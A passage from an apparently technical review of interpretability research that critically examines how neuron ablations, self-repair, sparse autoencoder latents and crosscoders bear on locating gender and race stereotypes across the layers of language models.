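The ablations also suggest that influence may not be concentrated at the end of the model. In Llama-Scope, the size of a latent's effect had a weak negative correlation with depth (−0.190 for language-agnostic latents and −0.116 for the rest). Removing latents from earlier layers therefore tended to have slightly larger effects, although attribution had ranked the last layer highest.

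### Neurons that a probe needs but the model may not

In a thesis on two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, D'Souza found a sharper contrast between what a probe uses and what affects the output. D'Souza recorded the outputs of all attention heads for a stereotypical sentence from StereoSet and its anti-stereotypical counterpart, joined the two records in random order, and trained a small neural network to tell which was which. The network was about 73% accurate for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

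To find out which heads the probe relied on, D'Souza estimated each head's Shapley value, which is the average change in the probe's performance when that head is added, over many random orders of adding the heads. D'Souza then ranked the neurons in the top 10% of heads the same way, where a neuron is one of the 64 numbers a head outputs. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the probe to chance in both models, compared with about 20% when removing whole heads.

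Setting the high-ranking neurons to zero while the model itself ran lowered the StereoSet score from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama and from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2. A score of 50 means no preference for stereotypical sentences. The changes correspond to roughly 23 and 5 of the 4,229 items. Both models still preferred meaningful sentences to unrelated ones about as often as before.

In an earlier experiment in the thesis, D'Souza ranked GPT-2's neurons by the ratio of their activation on stereotypical words to their activation on anti-stereotypical or unrelated ones. One ratio was above 700,000, probably because the denominator was close to zero. Zeroing the top 100 neurons of each type, one at a time, reduced the likelihood of the stereotypical completion by 0.01% to 0.03% on average, and between 41% and 51% of these ablations made it more likely.

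D'Souza concludes that the stereotype is a direction in the residual stream supported by many neurons, so the remaining neurons can carry the signal when some are removed. In the thesis's toy example, removing the selected neurons lowers the signal from 1.0 to 0.5. This shows a contribution spread over many neurons, since no other component compensates for the loss. Redundancy is the stronger claim that the remaining components could supply most or all of the missing signal.

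### How later components compensate

Redundancy of this kind would be a form of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model partly compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect. In one of their examples, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on another prompt, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer. The effect appeared even though their model was trained without dropout, which had commonly been suspected as the cause.

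Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with the drop in that logit after replacing the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several models, but it was partial and very uneven. On some words it was close to zero, and on others the logit rose after the replacement.

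Removing components one at a time can rank them in the wrong order when later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to the preference for "she" after "nurse", and later layers restore 0.3 when we remove it. A second head adds only 0.3, but nothing compensates for its removal. The measured effects are 0.2 and 0.3, so the first head appears less important even though it contributes more in the intact model.

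Some self-repair requires no backup at all. The model's final rescaling divides the vector by a factor $S$ that depends on its length. An ablation often shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. With the head's direct contribution at the original scale written as $D$, and assuming that the replacement contributes nothing and no other component changes, the formula of Rushing and Nanda becomes

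$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

If the original logit is 10, $D$ is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, compared with $-0.5$ without rescaling. One rough estimate is that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling should matter less for the difference between two logits. If the logit for "she" is 2 higher than the logit for "he", the same rescaling adds only 0.04 to the difference.

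Another part of the repair comes from counterweights like those of Ahmad and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that act this way, and a few of them often accounted for much of the repair, but those few changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the words they examined. A list of compensating neurons from the nurse prompts might therefore not apply to other occupations.

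Neighbouring layers can oppose each other on a much larger scale. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They found through interventions that a layer adjusts this opposition to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Deleting a layer's contribution therefore also removes part of the next layer's opposition, so the output may change less than the size of the deleted contribution suggests.

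This pattern means that a bias feature in one layer's output might be gone after the next. But the experiments did not test stereotypes, and an average over whole layers doesn't show that any particular bias feature gets corrected. The pattern also can't explain D'Souza's result for GPT-2, because GPT-2 lacks it.

### Redundant neurons or the wrong ones?

Self-repair makes D'Souza's conclusion possible, but the ablation's weak effect does not establish it. The selected neurons may instead have had little to do with the model's preference for stereotypes. D'Souza chose them because the *probe* relied on them, and later layers may use different information.

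The thesis contains evidence for this rival explanation. A classifier that used only GPT-2's initial word embeddings also reached 73% accuracy, matching the probe on all the attention heads. Much of what the probe learned could therefore be which words tend to appear in StereoSet's stereotypical sentences, such as "dirty" rather than "clean". Neurons that encode these words would help the probe even if the model didn't use those neurons to connect the words with a group.

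The choice of neurons also made a large difference in the study by Gamboa and colleagues, where neurons chosen for their effect on the output mattered far more than neurons chosen for their activity on biased text. That study used larger models and a different test from D'Souza's, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

Partial self-repair would also have to be unusually strong to hide the right neurons. McGrath and colleagues found that it restored 70% of the effect on logits in the middle layers. If it restored the same share of the effect on the StereoSet score, Llama's fall of 0.54 points would have been 1.8 points without repair, out of a total bias of 8.2. This comparison is rough because a StereoSet score is not a logit. Rushing and Nanda argue more generally that important components usually remain visible despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more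 than the rest. But they also warn that repair can be complete on narrow tasks.

The StereoSet score may also hide an effect, because it doesn't measure how much more probable the stereotypical sentence is. If an ablation halved the difference in log-likelihood for every pair, the model would still prefer the same sentence in each pair, and the score would not change. D'Souza's toy example, in which half of the signal survives, therefore predicts no change in the score even without redundancy. Reporting the average difference in log-likelihood would remove this ambiguity.

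Setting a neuron to zero can remove more than the difference between two prompts. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 after "nurse" and 4 after "engineer". Setting it to zero removes the difference of 1, but also the shared average of 4.5, which may serve other purposes. Setting it to 4.5 in both runs would remove only the difference. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the strength of a zeroing intervention depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeroing because it can considerably change the length of the residual stream vector. Zeroing one attention head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been supporting that word.

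Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, offers a more direct way to decide between redundancy and the wrong neurons. It removes a suspected set $S$ and measures whether any remaining component $u$ has become more important:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output when we remove $u$. In the toy model with a dormant backup, removing layer 3 changes the output by 0 while layer 2 is present and by 1 once layer 2 is gone, so the growth is 1. For the counterweight that subtracts 0.8 of the signal, the effect falls from 0.8 to 0, so the growth is −0.8. An irrelevant component has zero growth.

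On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, this score distinguished the eight known backup heads from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

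To apply this test to D'Souza's neurons, one would remove them together and then measure how much each remaining attention head and MLP affects the difference in log-likelihood between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. If the stereotype is encoded redundantly, some of these components should now have a larger effect, and removing them as well should make the difference much smaller. If D'Souza removed the wrong neurons, the effects of the other components should stay about the same. The thesis reports no such test, so its small effects are compatible with both explanations.

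## Do sparse features show that bias has its own representation?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get units, called latents, that mix fewer concepts than single neurons do. If a model represented gender in one set of latents and the link between women and nursing in another, we could switch off the second set and check whether the model still treated Julia as a woman's name.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

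An SAE takes a vector $x$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the word "nurse". In the basic design, latent $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that the latent reads and $c_i$ is an offset. For any one input, most latents come out at zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from the few that are active, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write as

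$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training minimises

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few latents. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the reconstruction error contained 1% to 15% of the variance. Part of a bias could therefore lie in the error, where nobody can interpret it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced how a classifier built on the same model infers people's occupations, and its diagrams include error terms next to the latents.

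Each dictionary covers one place in one layer. Marks and colleagues trained three per layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A feature that the residual stream carries forward gets a separate latent at each layer. Finding gender latents at every layer is therefore no stronger evidence that the layers compute gender jointly than finding that a probe works at every layer.

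### Choosing latents by correlation or by attribution

A dictionary may have 16,384 latents per layer, so researchers need a rule for choosing the relevant ones. *Correlation* compares a latent's activation with a group label over many inputs, and so finds latents that respond to, say, women's names. *Attribution* estimates how much the model's answer $y$ depends on the latent:

$$\text{IE}_i = \log p(y) - \log p(y \mid f_i = 0)$$

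Researchers usually estimate this from averaged gradients, much as Gamboa and colleagues did for neurons.

Neither rule is enough to identify a latent for a stereotype association. A latent that is active on women's names correlates with gender even if no later layer uses it. A latent that promotes the answer "Female" after every item on a list gets a high attribution score even if its effect is the same for "nurse" and "engineer". A latent for the association would have to respond to the occupation and push the answer towards a gender, so latents that both rules select might seem the best candidates.

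### Removing latents from Gemma-2

Shan and Mueller tested this in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Each prompt listed eight names or eight occupations and told the model to write a label after each one. The possible labels were two genders, four races or, for occupations only, five levels of education. The tasks used 400 names and 41 occupations, and each occupation appeared eight times per task.

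They ranked the latents in ready-made residual-stream SAEs and kept the top 100 per layer. They then set one of four groups of latents to zero:

- the latents with the highest attribution
- the latents with the highest correlation
- the latents on both lists
- the latents on the attribution list but not on the correlation list.

They describe a follow-up test that used the same procedure to remove latents at every other layer. In the 42-layer 9B model, that would be up to 2,100 latents at once.

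Their measure of bias is the KL divergence between an occupation's labels and a reference distribution:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of labels in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share in the reference, which is an even split for gender and race. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but its normalised scores imply base 2, so the maximum is 1 for gender and 2 for race. An occupation scores 1 whether the model always labels it female or always labels it male. KL therefore measures how uneven the labels are, whether or not they follow the stereotype. A model that ignored the occupations and assigned the four races in turn would score close to zero.

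The table shows the main results for the 9B model.

| Latents removed | Accuracy on names | KL for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Name task, attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Name task, correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Name task, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Name task, attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 |
| Occupation task, attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Occupation task, correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
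| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Name task, attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Name task, correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |

For race, removing the attribution latents from the name task lowered KL by 34% and accuracy on names by only two points. Keeping the latents that were also on the correlation list made almost no difference (0.615 against 0.599), so latents that track the group contributed little to the improvement. Removing the latents on both lists, which had seemed the best candidates, almost doubled KL.

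The reduction in KL for gender is unimpressive because it seems to amount to about three changed labels out of 328. KL fell by 6.1% on average, and nearly all of that came from cooks (0.59), CEOs (0.54) and supervisors (0.54). Each of these drops is the size that one changed label would produce. If the model labels an occupation male eight times out of eight and one label changes, KL falls from 1 to 0.46, a drop of 0.54. With seven valid labels, one change lowers it by 0.59.

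The follow-up test gives better evidence on gender. It used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Removing the latents selected by attribution raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. But removing those selected by the other three rules raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. Shan and Mueller didn't report the effect of removing the same number of random latents, which would show whether the choice of latents mattered at all.

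The 2B model labelled only 61.8% of names with the right race, which makes its results harder to interpret. Removing attribution latents lowered KL divergence by about 24% for gender and 3% to 4% for race.

### When removing latents made the labels worse

The same method backfired for education, where removing the attribution latents raised KL by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. Before the removal, the model labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25%. Afterwards, it always chose "Bachelor". Its labels for counsellors changed from mostly "Master" to 86% "Bachelor". Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse": the model falls back on the most common answer once it loses the information that distinguishes the occupations.

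Removing the correlation latents lowered KL divergence by 31%. However, the divergence is measured from the actual distribution of qualifications in each occupation according to US labour statistics, so the task tests knowledge more than stereotypes. The improvement was also uneven. The share of lawyers labelled "Doctoral" fell from 100% to 43%, although American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate.

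The education result suggests another explanation for the improvement on race. An ablation may simply remove information about the occupations. KL would then rise if the model defaulted to a single label and fall if it spread its answers over several. Ruling this out would require checking whether the model still distinguishes occupations in ways unrelated to race.

### Formality or formatting?

Shan and Mueller also describe what five of the most influential latents respond to: numbers and time frames, dates, programming syntax, technical terms, and code. None of the five responds to a demographic group, and all are in layers 29 to 39. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model treats formal and technical language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with particular groups.

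Latents for code and numbers might instead simply help the model format its output. The model had to answer every prompt with a list that had a dash after each item and a new line for each pair, which looks like code or data. Consistent with this, removing attribution latents made the output on average 30% more surprising to another language model, a measure Shan and Mueller use to detect messy formatting. Removing correlation latents increased this measure by only 4%.

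Descriptions of latents can also mislead, because they are usually based on general web text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* that a latent described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. We would have to look at the latents' activity on the occupation prompts to tell whether they detect formality or support the list format.

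Shan and Mueller's results also suggest that the latents are specific to the task. When they reversed the format so that the model had to write the label before the item, every ablation of race latents substantially reduced accuracy on names and made the occupation labels more lopsided.

### The attribute and the association may involve different layers

Despite these doubts, recognising a name's race and assigning races to occupations seem to depend partly on different latents. Removing one set made the occupation labels more even and barely affected recognition. Removing another set, the correlation latents from the occupation task, lowered recognition to 81.1% without making the occupation labels more even. Some of that drop may reflect general damage to the model, since an average of only 73.6% of answers were valid labels in the race-and-occupation condition.

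If the attribute and the association have different latents, they could also be spread over layers differently. A model might get "woman" directly from the embedding of "Julia" and carry it through every layer, but compute the link to nursing in two or three later ones. We would then find persistence for the attribute and a multi-step circuit for the association, and an experiment on names would give us no information about that circuit.

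The removed latents may have helped the model recognize the race associated with a name, even though recognition remained intact without them. Layers between the edited ones, or latents outside the top 100, could have supplied that information again.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used latents to remove gender from an occupation classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. Before this removal, on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier identified the occupation 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

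Their method, SHIFT, first uses attribution to find the latents that affect the classifier's accuracy, and here it found 67. A person then reads the texts that activate each latent and decides whether that latent is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender, and set them to zero. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. After further training on the original biographies, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing 55 neurons instead gave an accuracy of only 75.5%, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them.

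But the task may be too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Biographies contain many words such as "he" and "she", and removing ten latents from the SAE directly after the embedding gives 85.6% accuracy. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts gives 93.7% without an SAE. Latents that detect particular words are therefore enough to produce most of the effect, and the information they capture is present before the first layer runs.

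SHIFT also removes a demographic attribute, not a stereotype association that the language model learned. The classifier learned to link gender with occupation from training data that Marks and colleagues deliberately skewed. SHIFT's success is therefore compatible with any account of how a language model distributes its own stereotypes across layers.

### Latents that respond to a group and a stereotype

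Some latents seem to combine a group with a stereotype. Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries through Gemma-2 and trained a classifier to predict from its middle-layer latents whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both the 2B and the 9B model, the most predictive latent responded to "African-American". That latent alone separated the groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and, in some notes, gunshot wounds.

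They then increased this latent's activation while the model assessed whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. Increasing the activation of latents for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, but those latents were in later layers, so the comparison is not exact. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

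This is strong evidence that activity in the latent can produce a stereotyped judgement, but weaker evidence that the model has a single feature for the association. The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents two things that often occur together than when two latents do, so the SAE may have merged separate features. The latent might also represent only race, with later layers adding the link to violence.

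In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) tested whether religion and violence activate the same latents. They collected the 20 most active latents for sentences such as "This is the Quran" and compared them with those for words such as "terrorist". Islam shared the most latents with violence in all five models, for example 45 in Gemma-2-2B compared with 36 or 37 for the other religions. A second measure counted crime-related words in the texts that most activated the religion latents. Islam scored highest in the three Gemma models, while Hinduism scored highest in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B.

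The large overlap for every religion suggests that many of these latents respond to something generic, such as the sentence pattern. The counts are also hard to interpret, because Islam shared 22 latents with violence in Gemma-2-9B, but Simbeck and Mahran report only 18 distinct latents for all the religious prompts combined. They didn't change any latents, so their results show co-activation but can't establish an effect on the output.

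### Editing latents in realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace found that removing race latents worked well on a simple task. When the 2B model invented a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, the patient was Black in 88% of cases. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the "African-American" latent lowered it to 46%. The task required the model to state the patient's race, so removing the latent may have worked largely by making the model less likely to write "Black" or "African-American".

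Removing race latents largely failed to reduce bias when the models had to assess a case. The models read clinical notes that differed only in the patient's race, or decided whether to offer pain medication to patients who all needed it. Before any intervention, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" varied with race by 0.15 to 0.51 across the five tests. Removing seven race latents from the 2B model or nine from the 9B model narrowed this racial gap in only two tests, by 0.03 and 0.05. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four tests. In the fifth, which concerned cocaine abuse, the instruction over-corrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

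Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. It need not be dispersed across layers, though. Layers 13 onwards get information only from the residual stream after layer 12. If an edit at every token had completely removed race from that stream, no later layer could have restored it. The information must have survived elsewhere in the same stream, for instance in latents they had not selected.

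They also tried removing race latents from five successive layers and concluded that this worked no better than editing one layer. They measured the percentage change in the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits for a given note, which was at most 3.0%, compared with 2.9% when they edited one layer. That measure is too coarse to show whether the five-layer edit removed more of the effect of race. If the difference is 5 logits and race accounts for 0.15 logits of it, removing the whole effect of race would change the difference by only 3%. We would need the gap between the Black and white versions of each note after the five-layer edit.

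Gender may behave differently from race. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that gender information was highly localized in the middle MLP layers and that they could reliably change it by patching. But they edited model components instead of SAE latents, so the difference in method could also explain the contrast with race.

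Side effects have been a problem since early work on steering, which means turning latents up or down while the model runs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the summary in *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, Anthropic studied 29 latents related to social biases and found that steering sometimes had off-target effects. Steering a latent for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse. However, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, overall, steering reduced both bias and performance. Both could be true if the loss of performance depends on the latent and how far one turns it up.

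The neutrality latent is of limited help in locating stereotypes. It reduces nine kinds of bias at once, but it may do this by making the model give balanced answers while the nine associations remain in place. A lower bias score also does not guarantee that steering had the intended effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

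### What ablating many layers can reveal

If we set the amount of the gender direction $v$ to zero after every layer of the four-layer toy model, the final amount is zero whether one layer wrote it, four layers each wrote a quarter, or a backup layer would have written it if the first had not. Ablation at all layers therefore can't distinguish between persistence, joint computation and redundancy. Shan and Mueller's reduction in race bias can't distinguish between them either. Their procedure selected 100 latents in each layer, so it would have selected latents throughout the model even if only one layer had computed the association.

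They do report that the top 100 latents accounted for 75% to 85% of a layer's total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the first. Because these are shares of each layer's own total, they can't be used to compare one layer's influence with another's.

Removing latents at all layers is still useful for testing whether the selected latents matter together, because later layers can't compensate by activating the same latents again. If the bias remains, the model must be using something outside the selection, either other latents or the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the bias disappears, the selected latents may be responsible, but only if the bias remains after removing an equal number of random latents with similar activity. This comparison matters more when more layers are edited, because each edit can damage the model in ways unrelated to bias.

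Ablations at single layers could narrow down the explanations, but what they show depends on the type of SAE. As with patching, an edit to the residual stream affects everything that earlier layers have written in that direction. With SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, such as those from Marks and colleagues, one can remove one layer's contribution and leave the rest in place. One would then have to remove several layers' contributions both separately and together, which the single-latent ablations on SHADES did not do either.

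## How can one tell whether features in different layers are the same feature?

To remove a gender feature from several layers at once, we have to know which latents represent it at, say, layer 10 and layer 20. Separate SAEs don't provide this match, because each one learns and numbers its latents independently. Researchers have tried matching latents after training and training a single dictionary on several layers at once, but both approaches require a definition of "the same feature".

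### Same direction or same inputs?

Lindsey and colleagues distinguish two definitions of "the same feature". Latents at different layers can qualify if they point in the same direction, or if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions.

A rotated copy of "female name" is therefore the same feature by its inputs but a different one by its direction. The definitions can also disagree when the direction stays the same but the inputs change. For example, layer 5 could write a direction $u$ only for women's names, and layer 10 could write the same $u$ after "nurse". The model would then have one gender feature by direction but two by inputs, because $u$ would be active only on names at layer 5 but on both names and "nurse" at layer 10.

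Each definition misses something when the feature is a stereotype. A later layer that reads $u$ gets the same signal whether it came from Julia's name or from the word "nurse", so the direction is what matters for everything the model does afterwards. But if we treat $u$ as one feature in every layer, we overlook that the stereotype enters at layer 10. Comparing the inputs that activate the feature in each layer would reveal that step, but it would also count any two features that always occur together as one.

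*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* suggests that such disagreements are common. It trains one SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate example, so a latent has the same direction at every layer. For a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. If the residual stream simply carried features forward, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. The variance of a latent's activity over layers was about 100 times larger when pooled over many tokens than for a single token.

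Gradual rotation doesn't seem to explain this. The paper repeated the experiment after translating each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer, and the latents were not obviously active at more layers. But the method may make features seem to persist for fewer layers than they do. It rescales every vector to the same variance and keeps only the strongest latents, 32 in the main experiments. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a feature of constant size makes up a shrinking share of it and could drop out of the top 32 while still being present.

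### Matching latents after training

The simplest approach is to train an SAE at each layer and look for pairs of similar latents. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues used statistical relationships to link each latent to the most similar ones in the next layer. Many features passed through from the previous layer, some later features were close to logical combinations of earlier ones, and some became more specialised. A multi-step circuit should produce such combinations. For example, a latent for "woman in a hospital" might be active only when latents for "female name" and "hospital" both are. But a statistical relationship doesn't establish that the model computes the later latent from the earlier ones.

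Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match latents without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, compares the SAEs' weights. In its simplest form it pairs every latent $i$ at layer $A$ with a latent $\pi(i)$ at layer $B$ so that the total distance between their output directions is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \left\| d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \right\|^2$$

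The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.2 to the total and an unrelated pair adds about 2. Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 in which a latent switches on only when its input passes a learned threshold. These thresholds rise with depth as the residual stream grows, so the team multiplied each direction by its threshold before comparing, which improved the matches.

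Balagansky and colleagues then gave a language model the published descriptions of matched latents and asked whether the meanings were the same. Pairs with small distances tended to have the same meaning, but almost no pairs did in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10 of 26. They attribute this mainly to the SAEs, whose number of active latents varies a lot between the early layers. They also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things and so be hard to describe. The result therefore need not mean that Gemma 2 replaces its early features at every layer.

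One can chain matches to follow a latent over many layers, but match quality falls as the layers get further apart. The method also gives every latent exactly one partner. If a layer computes a new feature, the method still pairs it with something from the layer before, and if a feature splits in two, one half gets an unrelated partner. A match is therefore informative only if the two latents' directions are close. Because the method compares directions, it also misses a feature whose direction changes between layers.

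### Different seeds give different latents

Even SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents were less stable across seeds than those trained with the basic design's sparsity penalty.

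If most latents don't match between two SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds, a gender latent at layer 10 may have no match at layer 11 only because the second SAE divided the same information differently. Researchers should therefore compare the match rate between layers with the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same layer. If both rates are 30%, the model's features may not have changed between layers.

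The disagreement is less serious for features that matter to the output. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. The unstable ones were mostly rare latents that responded to surface details of the text, and removing one had little effect.

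Unstable latents can also reflect real structure. Suppose information about gender fills a plane, with no preferred axes. One SAE might place its latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every cosine between the two sets has an absolute value of 0.71, so no latent has a close match, yet both sets span the same plane. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional space but different latents. For a stereotype, it may therefore be safer to compare the spaces that groups of latents span than to look for one latent at each layer.

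Another approach is to train the dictionaries so that their features correspond across layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. In GPT-2 Small, a latent's five strongest successors received 50% of its total connection weight to the next layer with this method, compared with 21% for ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2 Large, they could follow a latent for positive evaluations from layer 14 to layer 17, but a latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

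Kaneko and colleagues warn that this measure overlaps with the training objective, so a high score partly reflects the training itself. Latents with the same number in different layers can also represent different features. When Kaneko and colleagues made all layers share one encoder, so that latent 500 read the same direction in every layer, the share fell to 19%, lower than for separate SAEs.

### Crosscoders

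A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning one set of latents for several layers. Each latent reads from all of them and has a single activation:

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; \sum_\ell w_i^\ell \cdot x_\ell + c_i\right)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $w_i^\ell$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads there. The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer from the same activations, using a separate output direction $v_i^\ell$ for each layer:

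$$\hat{x}_\ell = b^\ell + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^\ell$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|v_i^\ell\|$$

The length $\|v_i^\ell\|$ is the latent's *decoder norm* at layer $\ell$. It is large if the latent contributes a lot to that layer's reconstruction and zero if it contributes nothing.

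A crosscoder defines a feature by its inputs, because the feature's output directions can differ across layers. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two features that persist over five layers and combine at the third layer to form a new feature. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents, five for each original feature and three for the new one, while an ideal crosscoder would need three, one per feature.

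In Lindsey and colleagues' 18-layer model, a crosscoder reconstructed the activations much better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most of its latents had their largest decoder norm at one particular layer. Some were confined to a few layers, but many had substantial norms at most or all layers. The latents' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted even between layers where the norm stayed high. The researchers take this drift as a sign that the residual stream doesn't just relay these features passively.

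They caution that these results are consistent with joint computation but don't establish it, since amplification could also explain them. Decoder norms spread across many layers could even come from persistence alone, because a crosscoder needs a nonzero norm to reconstruct the feature at every layer where it is still in the residual stream.

A latent whose direction drifts across layers may also combine two features that always occur together. Suppose layer 1 writes $u$ for "female name", and layer 3 reads it and writes $v$ for "expect the pronoun she". If the two always occur together in the training text, a crosscoder can represent both with one latent instead of two. The latent's direction would be $u$ after layers 1 and 2, and $u + v$ after layers 3 and 4. It would look like a single drifting feature, although the model has performed two steps.

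A shared activation also makes layers appear to agree even if they don't. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a comparison of language models instead of layers. An earlier method selected the active latents jointly for all the models, and the latents' activations then correlated strongly across models. When each model had to select its latents alone, the correlations were lower than with the paper's new method. Part of the original agreement came from the joint selection. With a crosscoder, we should likewise check whether a gender latent can be read from each layer separately.

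### Wide decoder weights, narrow dependence

Demou and colleagues made a check of this kind. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B, and measured each latent's spread over layers in two ways. *Norm coherence* uses the decoder norms $N_\ell = \|v_i^\ell\|$:

$$c^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell}$$

It is 1 if all the weight is at one layer and 8 if it is equal at all eight. *Functional coherence* has the same form but replaces $N_\ell$ with $S_\ell$, the average proportional change in the latent's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$:

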